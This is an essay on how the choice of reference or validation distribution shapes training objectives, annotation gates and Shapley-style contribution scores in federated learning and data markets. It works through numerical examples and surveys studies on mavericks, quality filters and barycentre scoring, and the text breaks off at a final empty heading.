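# Whose Reference Distribution Defines Good Behaviour When Many Groups Shape a Model

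## What a reference distribution is and where it enters a model

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. The examples often come from many contributors, such as people typing on phones, hospitals with records of the same disease, or paid workers who compare chatbot answers. Contributors have different circumstances and sometimes different views, so a model that suits one of them may serve another badly. People therefore need a standard for judging whether the model is good or whether a contributor improved it. The reference distribution is the distribution of cases and correct or preferred answers that they use as this standard. The evaluator is the party that chooses the reference distribution, usually by supplying the evaluation data.

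A distribution describes which cases occur, how often, and with which answers. A loss measures how wrong the model is on one case, and training adjusts the model until its average loss is small. L_D(h) is the usual notation for the average loss of a model h over a distribution D. The subscript matters because the same model can have a low average loss under one distribution and a high one under another. Nobody can inspect a whole distribution, so the evaluator uses a validation set, a finite sample of cases that stands in for it.

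Suppose a phone assistant has to decide whether "tea at six" in a message means a hot drink or an evening meal. In much of southern England it means the drink, and in much of the north it means the meal. The assistant does not know where the user lives, so it must give everyone the same answer. Its examples come from 50 phones. Ten belong to heavy users in the south, with 80 examples each, and 40 belong to northerners, with five each, which makes 800 "drink" examples and 200 "meal" examples. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0. Averaged over the examples, "drink" has a loss of 0.2 and "meal" a loss of 0.8. If each phone counts equally instead, the losses swap, because "drink" is wrong on 40 of the 50 phones. All the labels are correct, and which answer is better depends on whether the average is taken over examples or phones.

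The data in this example are non-iid, which means that their distribution differs from one contributor to another. ("Iid" stands for "independent and identically distributed", the usual assumption that every contributor's data is a random draw from the same source.) Non-iid data are common in practice. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) notes that hospitals in different regions see different patients, and that banks in different countries have customers with different investment habits. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a large survey, sorts the ways in which data can be non-iid, and one of its distinctions directly affects whose reference counts. Sometimes only the cases differ. For example, people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths, and one model can in principle read them all. Sometimes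 the same case has different answers for different people, because of personal preference or regional usage. "Tea at six" is a case of this second kind, so no single answer can be right for everyone.

### The reference inside ordinary federated training

Federated learning trains one model with many contributors, who keep their data and send only model updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. In each round of training, a central server sends the current model to a selection of phones. Each phone improves the model a little on its own data and sends back its changes, which the server averages into a new model for the next round.

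The averaging needs weights. McMahan and colleagues wrote the quantity to minimise as

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Fₖ(w),

where w stands for the model's parameters, Fₖ(w) is the average loss on contributor k's data, nₖ is the number of examples that contributor k holds, and n is the total. A contributor with 80 examples counts sixteen times as much as a contributor with five. This looks like bookkeeping, but it fixes a reference distribution: the pool of contributors, weighted by sample size. In the tea example it selects "drink". Avent and colleagues, when they set out the non-iid problem, write the goal as a plain average over contributors, which would select "meal". Both formulas are standard, and they embody different references.

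In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) asked which expected loss federated learning seeks to minimise, and found no good reason why it should be the loss on the sample-weighted pool. In their hypothetical example, training reaches a large population of expensive phones, whose users are 70% software engineers and other technical people, and a small population of other phones, whose users are only 5% technical. Most of the phones that will run the model are of the second kind. Mohri and colleagues do not say how far the expensive phones dominate training, but if they supply 90% of the training examples and make up 10% of the phones in use, technical users account for about 64% of the reference and about 12% of the people served. The model can then do well on the loss its developers minimised and still fit most of its users poorly. Mohri and colleagues proposed an agnostic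 objective instead, which trains for the least favourable mixture of contributors in a stated set.

The 64% could arise without anyone intending it. A phone typically joins a training round only when it is plugged in, idle and on free wi-fi. Avent and colleagues list possible effects of such rules: night-shift workers may count for too much or too little, newer phones with faster processors may get their updates in before the round closes, and heavy users of a product may outweigh light ones. People who own no suitable device are left out entirely. The pool therefore reflects who was available, and the formula uses it as the standard.

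### Target, yardstick and gate

A reference distribution can be used in three ways. It can be a target, the distribution on which training minimises the loss, like the weighted pool of phones. It can be a yardstick for scoring a contributor. It can also be a gate, used to decide whose data stays in.

Data markets offer the plainest example of a reference distribution. *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a buyer who values several data sources, including annotators, by comparing a sample from each with the buyer's own "gold standard" validation set. *KAIROS* (2025), another valuation method, takes training data from a "noisy" distribution and validation data from a "clean" one, and values each data point by its effect on the distance between the two. The method assumes that the validation data are clean and does not test this, yet the scores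 depend heavily on it. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026), Shen, Yang and Liu added random noise to the validation set and left the training data unchanged. The Shapley values, which credit data with its average marginal effect on performance, shrank towards zero, and Shen and colleagues concluded that such values are "not purely intrinsic properties of training data". An evaluator also has to decide how to weigh different kinds of mistakes, and according to *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025), that choice is open enough that an evaluator can find a scoring rule that favours chosen contributors.

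Gates vary in strictness, and some can change people's answers without removing anyone. Some federated systems try to keep out saboteurs by discarding or shrinking updates that are "highly dissimilar to others", as Huang and colleagues describe, which makes the majority of contributors the reference. Annotation projects more often set an agreement threshold. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) presents a dataset of comments on the July 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, labelled for sentiment. The project admitted only annotators who reached 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, and all 14 candidates passed. It also mixed test items with known answers into the work. Annotators who fell below the threshold had to stop, retrain on the ambiguous cases and qualify again, while reviewers rechecked the affected batches.

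One party may control all three jobs. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions partly from human rankings of its answers, is the best-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and that they labelled a set of sensitive texts and ranked sample answers themselves. They then chose labellers partly by agreement with those labels and rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75%. They used the chosen labellers' rankings to train a reward model, whose scores for answers guided the rest of the training. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", in a passage quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026).

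The training target and the standard for final evaluation can differ even when the same group is responsible for both. The instructions for InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. A labeller who had faithfully followed the training instructions could have looked mistaken under the later ones.

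### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a contributor's departure from the reference matters depends on the question they were answering. Eisenhower was president of the United States in 1955, so a labeller who marks "Truman" as the correct answer is wrong, and many such departures are evidence of carelessness or ignorance. This inference requires a sound reference, because if the answer key listed Truman, careful labellers would lose points.

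Two labellers may disagree about whether an assistant should write a joke about a religion when a user requests one, even if they understand the request equally well and know the same facts about who might take offence, because one cares more about the user's freedom and the other about the believers. The evaluator's answer is one more view. A labeller's departure from it may be an error, such as misreading the request, but it may equally be a disagreement, and we can't tell which from the size of the difference alone.

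Coyne asks what role annotators are supposed to play in training from human feedback. They may be extending the designers' judgement to new cases, supplying evidence about something, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that checks on agreement between annotators make sense when annotators are tracking the designers' wishes or an external fact, but that both these checks and answer keys written by the designers are out of place when annotators report the views of a population or have authority in their own right. A survey can still be wrong about what a population thinks, but the correct answer is then something like "40% find this offensive". The views of people in that 40% are part of what the survey is measuring, so they don't count as errors.

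This distinction is often blurred in practice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising text, measured labellers' "accuracy" as how often they preferred the same summary as the researchers. It also says that much of the noise came from the comparisons being "quite difficult and subjective". "Accuracy" is an odd word for agreement on a subjective matter, but it makes sense if the researchers' taste is the declared target.

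Labelling a post as offensive depends partly on facts, such as what a word means in a given dialect, whom it refers to, and whether the writer was quoting somebody. It also requires a judgement about how much hostility is too much. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of posts that annotators had sorted into hate speech, offensive and normal, and found disagreement on 48.7% of 15,383 training posts. In the test set, annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the offensive posts and 35.5% of the normal ones. In over two fifths of all disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive". This pattern could mean that annotators understood the posts alike but drew the line in different places, or that they were unsure what the two labels meant.

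Evidence about who the annotators are strengthens the first reading. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of a targeted group with ratings by outsiders and found reliable differences. Outsiders gave higher ratings to posts aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts aimed at some other targets. An evaluator who took outsiders as the reference would therefore mark some insiders as too lenient and others as too sensitive. Insiders can also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that communities have reclaimed, stresses that people within one identity group read the same language differently.

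Dataset builders still usually end up with one answer per post. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that took a simple majority and nine that threw out the disputed items. It calls a single label appropriate when the guidelines are meant to impose one reading, and counterproductive when the purpose is to record how people's judgements vary. More than half of the datasets did not report who the annotators were, so later users cannot tell whose reading the label records.

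### What "low quality" measures

This suggests, though the claim still needs testing, that when an evaluator calls a contributor's data "low quality", the phrase often means that the data lie far from the evaluator's own. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the filters that developers use to pick web pages for training language models. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The filter scores a page by how much it resembles books, Wikipedia and popular web articles as opposed to random web text. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, writing about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points above writing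 about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points.

Wealthier schools might produce better newspapers, so the link with wealth proves little by itself. The stronger evidence is that the scores did not match other standards of quality that Gururangan and colleagues tried, such as literary prizes and factuality ratings for news sources.

Some data is bad, and filters remove much of the web's boilerplate and garbled text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained models on progressively stricter selections and found that accuracy on a set of test questions generally rose. They agree that the quality such a filter measures is close to similarity of style or subject. But they also show that the score is a ratio, so a page scores well if it is likely under the reference collection and unlikely under the ordinary web. With several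 reference collections, models trained on the strictest selections got worse at predicting the collection itself, while still improving on the test questions. Much of the benefit came from removing noise, not from resemblance to the reference. So "far from the evaluator's data" does not fully describe what filters reject, even for the filters it fits best.

Contribution scores can also detect bad data. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) randomly flipped a growing share of one seller's labels, and the seller's score fell steadily until it was negative. The researchers knew those labels were wrong because they had flipped them, but an evaluator in a real market sees only the score. If the northern phones' 200 examples were tested against a validation set from the south, every label would look flipped, even though each accurately records what its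 user meant.

Other checks depend less on which answer a contributor gives. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project that set out to collect differing preferences about chatbot answers but still removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality or performance checks. The checks included attention tests and, for 28% of the annotations in the main phase, a written reason for the choice. Auditors looked for poor reasons, copied text and signs of AI writing. They still had to judge what counted as a poor reason, but an annotator could pass that check whichever answer they preferred.

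## How contribution scores depend on the evaluator's data

Contribution scores, by contrast, depend directly on which answers a contributor gives. A contribution score is meant to measure how much a contributor's data improved the model, and the evaluator's validation set determines what counts as an improvement. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) states the usual premise that a dataset's value is tied to the performance of a model trained on it. That performance must be measured on some set of cases, which in federated learning is usually kept on the server that runs the training. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) calls a server-side validation set standard for scores of this kind. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes using a small set that never leaves the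 server to measure how helpful a client, or contributor, "really is".

### From a validation set to a score

The calculation needs a utility function, which assigns a number to every set of contributors who might take part. Game theorists call such a set a coalition. Write S for a coalition, h_S for the model trained on its data, and L_D for average loss, as before. A common utility is then

U_D(S) = 1 − L_D(h_S).

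If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, this is the model's accuracy. In practice the evaluator computes it on the validation set.

The simplest score compares the full model with one trained without contributor i. If N is the set of all contributors, the leave-one-out score is

LOOᵢ = U(N) − U(N∖{i}),

where N∖{i} means everyone except i. Copies cause trouble for this score. If two hospitals hold the same records, the model loses nothing when either one leaves, so both score zero even if nobody else has those records.

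The Shapley value avoids this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1952 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine that the contributors join in a random order, and that the evaluator trains and tests a new model after each arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average change in utility at the moment they join:

φᵢ(U) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)].

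The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, n is the number of contributors, and |S| is the number in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With the two hospitals, whichever arrives first gets the credit, so on average each gets half.

The exact calculation requires training a model for every coalition, or more than a million models for 20 contributors. Researchers therefore usually estimate the value from a sample of orders. In federated learning, they often skip the retraining as well. The server averages the updates a coalition's members have already sent in a round and tests the resulting model.

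### An example with three contributors

Suppose three people answer the earlier question about the joke on religion, with 1 for writing it and 0 for refusing. A1 and A2 answer 1, and B answers 0. The model simply predicts p, the mean answer of the contributors included, or 1/2 if there are none. The evaluator tests it on other people's answers to the same question, of which a share q are 1. With squared error as the loss, the utility is

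U(p) = 1 − [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²].

Take q = 1, so that everyone in the validation set says yes. The utility becomes 1 − (1 − p)², and the coalitions score as follows:

- nobody predicts 1/2 and gets 0.75
- B alone predicts 0 and gets 0
- one A alone, or both As, predict 1 and get 1
- one A with B predicts 1/2 and gets 0.75
- all three predict 2/3 and get 0.889

B is equally likely to arrive first, second or last. If B arrives first, the utility falls from 0.75 to 0, a change of −0.75. If B arrives second, after one A, it falls from 1 to 0.75, a change of −0.25. If B arrives last, it falls from 1 to 0.889, a change of −0.111. B's Shapley value is the average of these changes, −0.370. The three Shapley values must add up to the total gain, 0.889 − 0.75 = 0.139, and A1 and A2 are interchangeable, so each of them gets 0.255.

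The same steps with other validation sets give these scores:

| Share of 1s in the validation set | Shapley, each A | Shapley, B | Leave-one-out, each A | Leave-one-out, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (q = 1) | 0.255 | −0.370 | 0.139 | −0.111 |
| Two thirds, the contributors' own shares (q = 2/3) | 0.051 | −0.074 | 0.028 | 0.111 |
| Half, each side counted equally (q = 1/2) | −0.051 | 0.074 | −0.028 | 0.222 |
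| None (q = 0) | −0.356 | 0.519 | −0.194 | 0.556 |

The contributors, their answers and the training are the same in every row. The Shapley values change sign at q = 7/12. If the validation set has 12 people and seven say yes, all three contributors score zero. Replacing one of the five who say no with somebody who says yes makes A1 and A2 useful contributors and B a harmful one. The opposite replacement makes A1 and A2 harmful and B useful.

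In the row for q = 2/3, B has the highest leave-one-out score but a negative Shapley value. If two thirds of the validation answers are 1, the best possible prediction is 2/3, which is what the model trained on all three people predicts. Without B, it would predict 1, and its utility would fall from 0.778 to 0.667. The Shapley value is negative because it also counts the orders in which B arrives first. In those orders, B's answer moves the prediction from 1/2 to 0 and lowers utility by 0.417, which outweighs the gains of 0.083 when B arrives second and 0.111 when B arrives last. An evaluator who removed everyone with a negative Shapley value would remove B and end up with a worse model by the evaluator's own standard, worse even than the untrained guess of 1/2.

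### Why mixing the evaluation data mixes the scores

In the table, each contributor's score moves in a straight line as q changes, and this holds far beyond the example. Suppose there are several groups, with distributions D₁, D₂ and so on, and the evaluator combines them with mixture weights λₖ that are not negative and sum to 1. The reference distribution is then D_λ = Σₖ λₖDₖ. For any fixed model, the average loss over a mixture is the same mixture of the average losses, so for every coalition

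U_λ(S) = Σₖ λₖ Uₖ(S),

where Uₖ is the utility on group k's data. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts utilities, with coefficients that depend on the number of contributors and not on the utility. The sums can therefore change places:

φᵢ(U_λ) = Σₖ λₖ φᵢ(Uₖ).

A contributor's score under mixed evaluation data is the λ-weighted mean of their scores under each group's data. For B at q = 2/3, this gives 2/3 × (−0.370) + 1/3 × 0.519 = −0.074, as in the table. The same argument applies to leave-one-out scores.

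The derivation requires a utility that is an average over cases, such as accuracy or average loss. The loss of the worst-served group is not such an average, and neither is the gap between two groups' approval rates. The derivation also requires that the validation set play no part in training. If the developers use it to decide when to stop training, for instance, a new validation set changes the models as well as their scores. The equality is only approximate for estimation methods that ignore contributions below a threshold.

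If a contributor scores above zero on every group's data, no choice of weights can make the overall score negative. If the signs differ between groups, the sign of the overall score depends on the evaluator's choice of weights λ. A group missing from the validation set has a weight of zero, whether or not the evaluator meant to leave it out.

An evaluator can also publish a separate score for each group, so that anyone can apply different weights without training any models. Shen and colleagues arrange their scores similarly, but by individual validation case. Their table has a row for each training record and a column for each validation case, and a record's value is the average of its row.

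Mathematicians value the Shapley formula because it is the only one that satisfies four axioms together, often called the fairness axioms. Contributors who have the same effect on every coalition get the same score, and those who never change the utility get zero. The scores add up to the total gain, and the scores for a sum of two utilities are the sums of the scores. All four axioms hold in every row of the table, so they give no reason to prefer one row over another. They govern how to divide a gain after someone has defined it. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, adds that the axioms "only gain practical legitimacy through stakeholder agreement" on how to score the outcomes.

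### What happens to rare records

The contributors in the previous example flatly contradict each other. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, used more ordinary data. They applied six valuation methods to nine public tabular datasets, covering subjects such as loan applicants, liver patients and software defects, and treated each record as a contributor. They set aside 20% of every dataset for validation and used accuracy on that part as the utility, mostly with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. To see how much routine cleaning affects the scores, they also deleted some entries and filled the gaps in 12 different ways. The effect was large. In a dataset about contraceptive choice, the Shapley rankings of the same records under two ways of handling the gaps had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean full agreement.

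One of the nine datasets records whether runs of a climate simulation succeeded or crashed, and 91.3% of them succeeded. Two common estimates of the Shapley value gave the crashes lower values than the successes. Measuring performance by accuracy probably explains much of this difference. If the validation data has roughly the same proportions, a model that always predicts success is already about 91% accurate. Learning to recognise crashes can add at most nine percentage points, and a crash record that makes the model predict crashes more often may cause it to misclassify successes, which are about ten times as common. Someone who wants to know when the simulation will crash would weigh the cases differently. Naggita and LaChance also tried a class-wise version of the Shapley value, which separates a record's effect on its own class from its effect on other classes. Under this version, the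 two classes had similar values.

Low values matter most when someone acts on them. Naggita and LaChance removed the 20% of records with the lowest values and compared the ratio of the smallest class to the largest before and after. With one Shapley estimate, the ratio fell in seven to nine of the nine datasets, depending on how the researchers had created and filled the gaps. With the other, it fell in all nine regardless of how they had done this. Leave-one-out results varied more, with the ratio falling in two to eight datasets. These counts treat small and large falls alike, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

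The cleaning did not always achieve its own aim either. In at least some of the climate runs, accuracy at first fell when low-valued records were removed and rose when high-valued ones were. Similarly, B has a low Shapley value at q = 2/3 but still improves the full model.

The results for social groups were mixed. In a German dataset on credit applicants, removing the lowest-valued 20% worsened the balance between the sexes under both Shapley estimates, in all 108 combinations of gaps and repairs. The balance between age groups never worsened under either estimate and generally improved. Naggita and LaChance also measured a fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in correct positive predictions or in mistaken ones, whichever is larger. Removal seldom narrowed this gap between the sexes. It narrowed the gap between age groups in about two thirds of the combinations under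 one Shapley estimate, but almost never under the other.

Data values therefore do not always count against minorities. A record that is rare in both the training and the validation data is at risk of a low score, but the outcome also depends on what the rare records contain and on estimation details that few contributors would hear about. Naggita and LaChance kept the validation set fixed throughout, so their results show how a majority-heavy validation set can affect scores, but not how much a different one would have changed them.

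### How much freedom the evaluator has

Contribution scores still depend on other choices after the validation set is fixed. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, observed that many of the decisions behind a Shapley value lie outside the machine-learning task. Their fuller study, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, measures how much such decisions matter. (A semivalue is any score that averages a contributor's effects on coalitions, such as the Shapley value or leave-one-out.) They use the term "ambiguity set" for a collection of utility functions that an analyst could defend equally well for the same task, and they examine three kinds.

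The analyst must decide how to handle very small coalitions. The Shapley formula uses the performance of models trained on only two or three records, although nobody would deploy such a model and some training methods cannot produce one. The analyst can train the model anyway, switch to a simpler method, or treat the coalition as empty. A widely used software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default.

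This choice changes the scores in the three-person example. Suppose the evaluator at q = 2/3 decides that one person's answer is too little to learn from, so the model predicts 1/2 until two people have joined. The final model and the validation set stay the same, but B's Shapley value rises from −0.074 to 0.037, and each A's value falls from 0.051 to −0.005.

Another ambiguity set contains different scales for the same performance. Mean squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, but the differences between models' scores depend on which is used, and Shapley values are averages of these differences. The last kind of ambiguity set covers different ways to weigh mistakes, such as false alarms and missed cases in a medical test.

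Diehl and Wilson ran experiments on three classification tasks and two regression tasks, varying one such choice at a time. They scaled the scores so that the average record earned one unit. In a credit dataset, the treatment of small coalitions could shift the median record's payout by about five units, and some payouts by up to 15. Rankings also changed, but with smaller consequences. If the analyst drops the lowest-valued 10% of records, between 2% and 5% of all records are kept under one defensible utility and dropped under another. That is sizeable relative to the 10% removed, but most records have the same outcome under both utilities. These choices therefore affect payments much more than filtering.

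This freedom lets an evaluator favour chosen contributors. One of the simplest ways is to try several defensible utilities and report the one that suits those contributors. Diehl and Wilson consider this among the hardest manipulations to detect. They call a set of utilities gameable if searching it adds little to the computation needed for the scores. The search takes almost no extra work when the utilities differ only in how they weigh errors. Diehl and Wilson measure a model's benefit as its true positive rate minus w times its false positive rate, where w is the relative weight of a false positive. Since Shapley values are linear in the utility, the evaluator can compute one set of scores for each rate, then get the scores for any w by subtracting w times the second set from the first.

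An evaluator who can choose the validation set has an even easier method. A score under mixed data is a weighted mean of the scores under each group's data, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. No mixture can therefore serve a contributor, or a set of contributors, better than putting all the weight on one group, chosen to suit them. The evaluator only needs to compute the favoured contributors' scores on each group's data and choose the group on which they score highest. Outsiders could not object to the arithmetic, and a validation set from one group may look natural if that group is the evaluator's usual clientele.

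Diehl and Wilson did not vary the validation set in their experiments. They write that leave-one-out's sensitivity to things like the metric and the test set is "intrinsic to the task and unavoidable", which is a reasonable view when everyone agrees on the task.

The noise experiments by Shen and colleagues varied the validation set only slightly. They tested a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case using the five training records most like it, on one artificial dataset and six real ones. Adding random noise to the details of a validation case changes its nearest neighbours, so different training records get the credit. With noise, the contribution scores shrank towards zero and fewer were positive. Noise in cases near the boundary between two classes mainly narrowed the spread of scores, while noise in clearer cases accounted for most of the drop in the number of positive scores.

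Shen and colleagues also propose a correction that rescales the noisy scores until their spread and share of positive values match those from the clean validation set. It works well in their tests, but using it requires already knowing which validation set is the right one. Their experiments also changed the data only within one population. If blurring the cases changes the scores, using cases from other people would probably change them more, but the experiments do not test that.

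### Contributors who alone hold a class of data

Federated learning provides a cleaner test because some contributors have unusual data that doesn't contradict anyone else's. For example, most contributors to a photo classifier might have pictures of cats and dogs, while only one has pictures of deer. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls such a contributor a maverick. A maverick's data belong almost entirely to a class that other contributors hardly have, though a few mavericks may share that class. A single model can learn to recognise all three animals, but it can't learn to recognise deer without the maverick's pictures.

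Huang, Chen and colleagues simulated 50 contributors, with the server selecting five in each round, and computed Shapley values whenever a maverick was selected. On two image datasets, a single maverick scored below the average of the selected contributors early in training and approached the average later. When there were two or three mavericks, they scored close to average. Even an average score was unfair by the paper's standard, under which a contributor's share of the total score should match their share of the data, because mavericks held more data than the others. That standard is debatable, since a contributor may not deserve a high score for many near-identical images, and the researchers themselves found that including a maverick in every round harmed accuracy in the long run. The low early scores are harder to defend, because that is when the model has most to learn from the maverick.

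Huang, Chen and colleagues assume that the test data closely match the contributors' combined data, including the rare class, deer, so missing deer data don't explain the maverick's low score. They argue mathematically, using several rough approximations, that the score is low because the maverick's update is far from everyone else's. Part of this argument appeared in the three-person example. A model that has learned only from the maverick recognises only deer, so it does badly on a test with every class. This lowers the maverick's Shapley value, even though the server would never use such a model.

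Low scores can then reduce a maverick's influence on the model. When the server chose contributors with probabilities proportional to their Shapley values, it rarely picked the maverick early on, and training needed about 100 rounds to come close to its best accuracy. When the server instead favoured contributors with unusual data at first, and less so later, training with the standard averaging method came close to its best accuracy almost immediately.

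In *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024) simulated training on handwritten digits with four ordinary contributors and one maverick, the only one with examples of one of the ten digits. The maverick's participation raised the model's accuracy, but its average Shapley value was considerably lower than the others'. Yang and colleagues therefore computed a separate score for each digit and added these up, giving more weight to digits the model read less accurately. In the terms used above, they set λ according to the model's current weaknesses instead of the make-up of the validation set, and the maverick's rewards went up.

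In a larger simulation with 48 ordinary contributors and two mavericks, their system reached 82.9% accuracy on the digits, compared with 74.5% for the best of six alternatives. The margin was smaller on a harder collection of colour photographs, at 64.8% to 62.7%. In each round, the system also searches for the set of updates that works best across the classes, so the gains cannot be attributed to the new scores alone. The experiment's results on rewards do support the formula, because the same data received a higher reward once the evaluator gave more weight to the cases that only the maverick could supply.

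According to Pejo (2026), earlier work had always scored contributors with an ordinary performance metric such as accuracy. Pejo's *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* scored the same contributors by the model's accuracy, its equal treatment of two groups, its tolerance of random noise and its resistance to deliberate attacks. The experiments covered images, film reviews and census data, with four or 20 contributors, whose data were similar in some runs and differently distributed in others. The four sets of scores were statistically uncorrelated, and a contributor who helped accuracy could be useless or harmful by another measure.

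All four of Pejo's measures used the same test data. The most direct experiment would keep the metric fixed and have groups with conflicting answers take turns supplying the validation set. No such experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. When a utility is an average over cases, it follows algebraically that the scores change with the weights on those cases. We still don't know how often, in real federations, a careful contributor's score would be positive on one group's data and negative on another's.

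### Worth to one evaluator

A defender of contribution scores can accept all of this and still hold that a score measures how useful some data is for the evaluator's task. On this view, a low score is correct if the data does little for that task, and it implies no criticism of whoever contributed the data.

It is largely right for a single buyer to value data by its own needs. Suppose a clinic wants to predict complications among its own patients, and it tests the records on offer against a good sample of those patients. Records from a very different population may not help, and the clinic has no duty to pay for them. The seller can offer them to another buyer, and they may score highly on that buyer's validation set. If the clinic says that its price reflects its own needs, a low price doesn't imply that the records are poor.

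Even so, the buyer has to use the right formula. A clinic that already has data from A1 and A2 and is deciding whether to add B's should use the leave-one-out score, which measures how much B's data would improve the model the clinic would otherwise have. At q = 2/3, this score is 0.111. B's Shapley value of −0.074 is meant for dividing the gain from a joint project among everyone in it, and a clinic that relied on it would turn down data it could use.

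Naggita and LaChance have other objections to pricing by data values. The owners have to hand over their data before they learn the price, and a buyer who controls the details of the calculation can push prices down. Naggita and LaChance suggest that it may often be fairer to fix prices in advance, without reference to any model's performance. These objections concern the bargaining, so the buyer may still be right about what the data is worth to the buyer.

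The defence fails when someone treats the score as a measure of data quality. *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) does this explicitly, reasoning that the Shapley value "naturally serves as a proxy for data quality" because the quality of a contributor's data influences their contribution to the model. But the contribution also depends on how well the data match the validation set, and the score does not separate the two effects. In the paper's proposed system, the scores factor into a reputation that guides whom the server selects in future. A contributor with accurate but unusual data could therefore get a bad reputation and be selected less often, which would make the model suit people like them even less.

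The formula for mixed data suggests checking a contributor's score on each group's validation data separately. If the score is negative for every group, no weighting of those groups will make it positive. That is a good reason to look for faults in the contributor's data, although the contributor might also belong to a group missing from the validation data. If the score is negative for one group and positive for another, it reflects whose answers the evaluator preferred, and it is a mistake to call the contributor's data low quality.

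The defence also fails when the contributors are supposed to govern a model together. Suppose several hospitals train a model they will all use, and contribution scores determine their payments or votes. Scoring data by its "worth for the evaluator's task" presupposes an agreed task, but the hospitals still have to decide what the task is. If one hospital supplies the validation set, the others' scores measure how well their data serves that hospital's patients. If votes follow the scores, the hospitals that resemble it will have the most say over the next validation set. A hospital with a low score can't solve the problem by taking its data elsewhere, as the seller in the market can, because it will still have to treat its patients with the model.

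The hospitals could build the validation set together. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* mentions one technique, in which each contributor generates artificial data resembling their own and the server combines these into a common test set. No single party then owns the set, but the hospitals still have to decide how much weight to give each part. The three people in the example would face the same decision. B's Shapley value is −0.074 if they weight the answers by the number of people who gave them, and 0.074 if they weight the two sides equally.

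## Scores that hide their reference in the crowd

If contributors cannot agree on how to weight a validation set, they might try to do without one. There are practical reasons too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoAst*, say that obtaining a validation set that covers every client's data is infeasible in real federations. Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, add that such a set may be biased relative to the data clients hold. Researchers have therefore developed scores that need no data from the evaluator. These scores still compare each contributor with something, usually a summary of the others.

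### Distance to a common centre

FedBary, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present in *Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning*, scores contributors before anyone trains a model. It uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving its data points. If the server has a validation set, contributors score higher the closer their data are to it. If not, the server computes a barycentre, or common centre, which is the distribution Q that minimises

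Σᵢ λᵢ W(Pᵢ, Q),

where Pᵢ is contributor i's distribution and W is the distance. Contributors then score higher the closer they are to Q.

The λᵢ are mixture weights again. Li and colleagues set them all equal and leave the choice of other weights to future work. Equal weights can favour a majority heavily. Suppose two contributors share the distribution M and a third has the distribution B. Moving Q away from M by some distance saves the third contributor at most that distance, but costs each of the other two the same amount. The minimum is therefore at M itself, so the majority are at distance zero and the third contributor is as far away as B is from M. The same happens whenever one distribution has more than half the weight. (Many definitions of a barycentre square the distances, which would put the centre a third of the way from M to B.)

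With a validation set, Li and colleagues can cite a theorem that bounds a model's validation loss in terms of the distance. Without one, they assume that the validation data would come from the barycentre, which makes the centre of the crowd the standard. In one test, four clients had similar data and a fifth had noisy inputs. The fifth was furthest from the barycentre, and they concluded that its data were "relatively irrelevant". They use the same word for any client whose distribution is far from the others, so it would apply to a careful hospital with unusual patients as well as to one with a broken scanner. Wrong labels hardly changed the distance, however, so FedBary may penalise unusual inputs more than unusual labels.

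### Agreement with the average update

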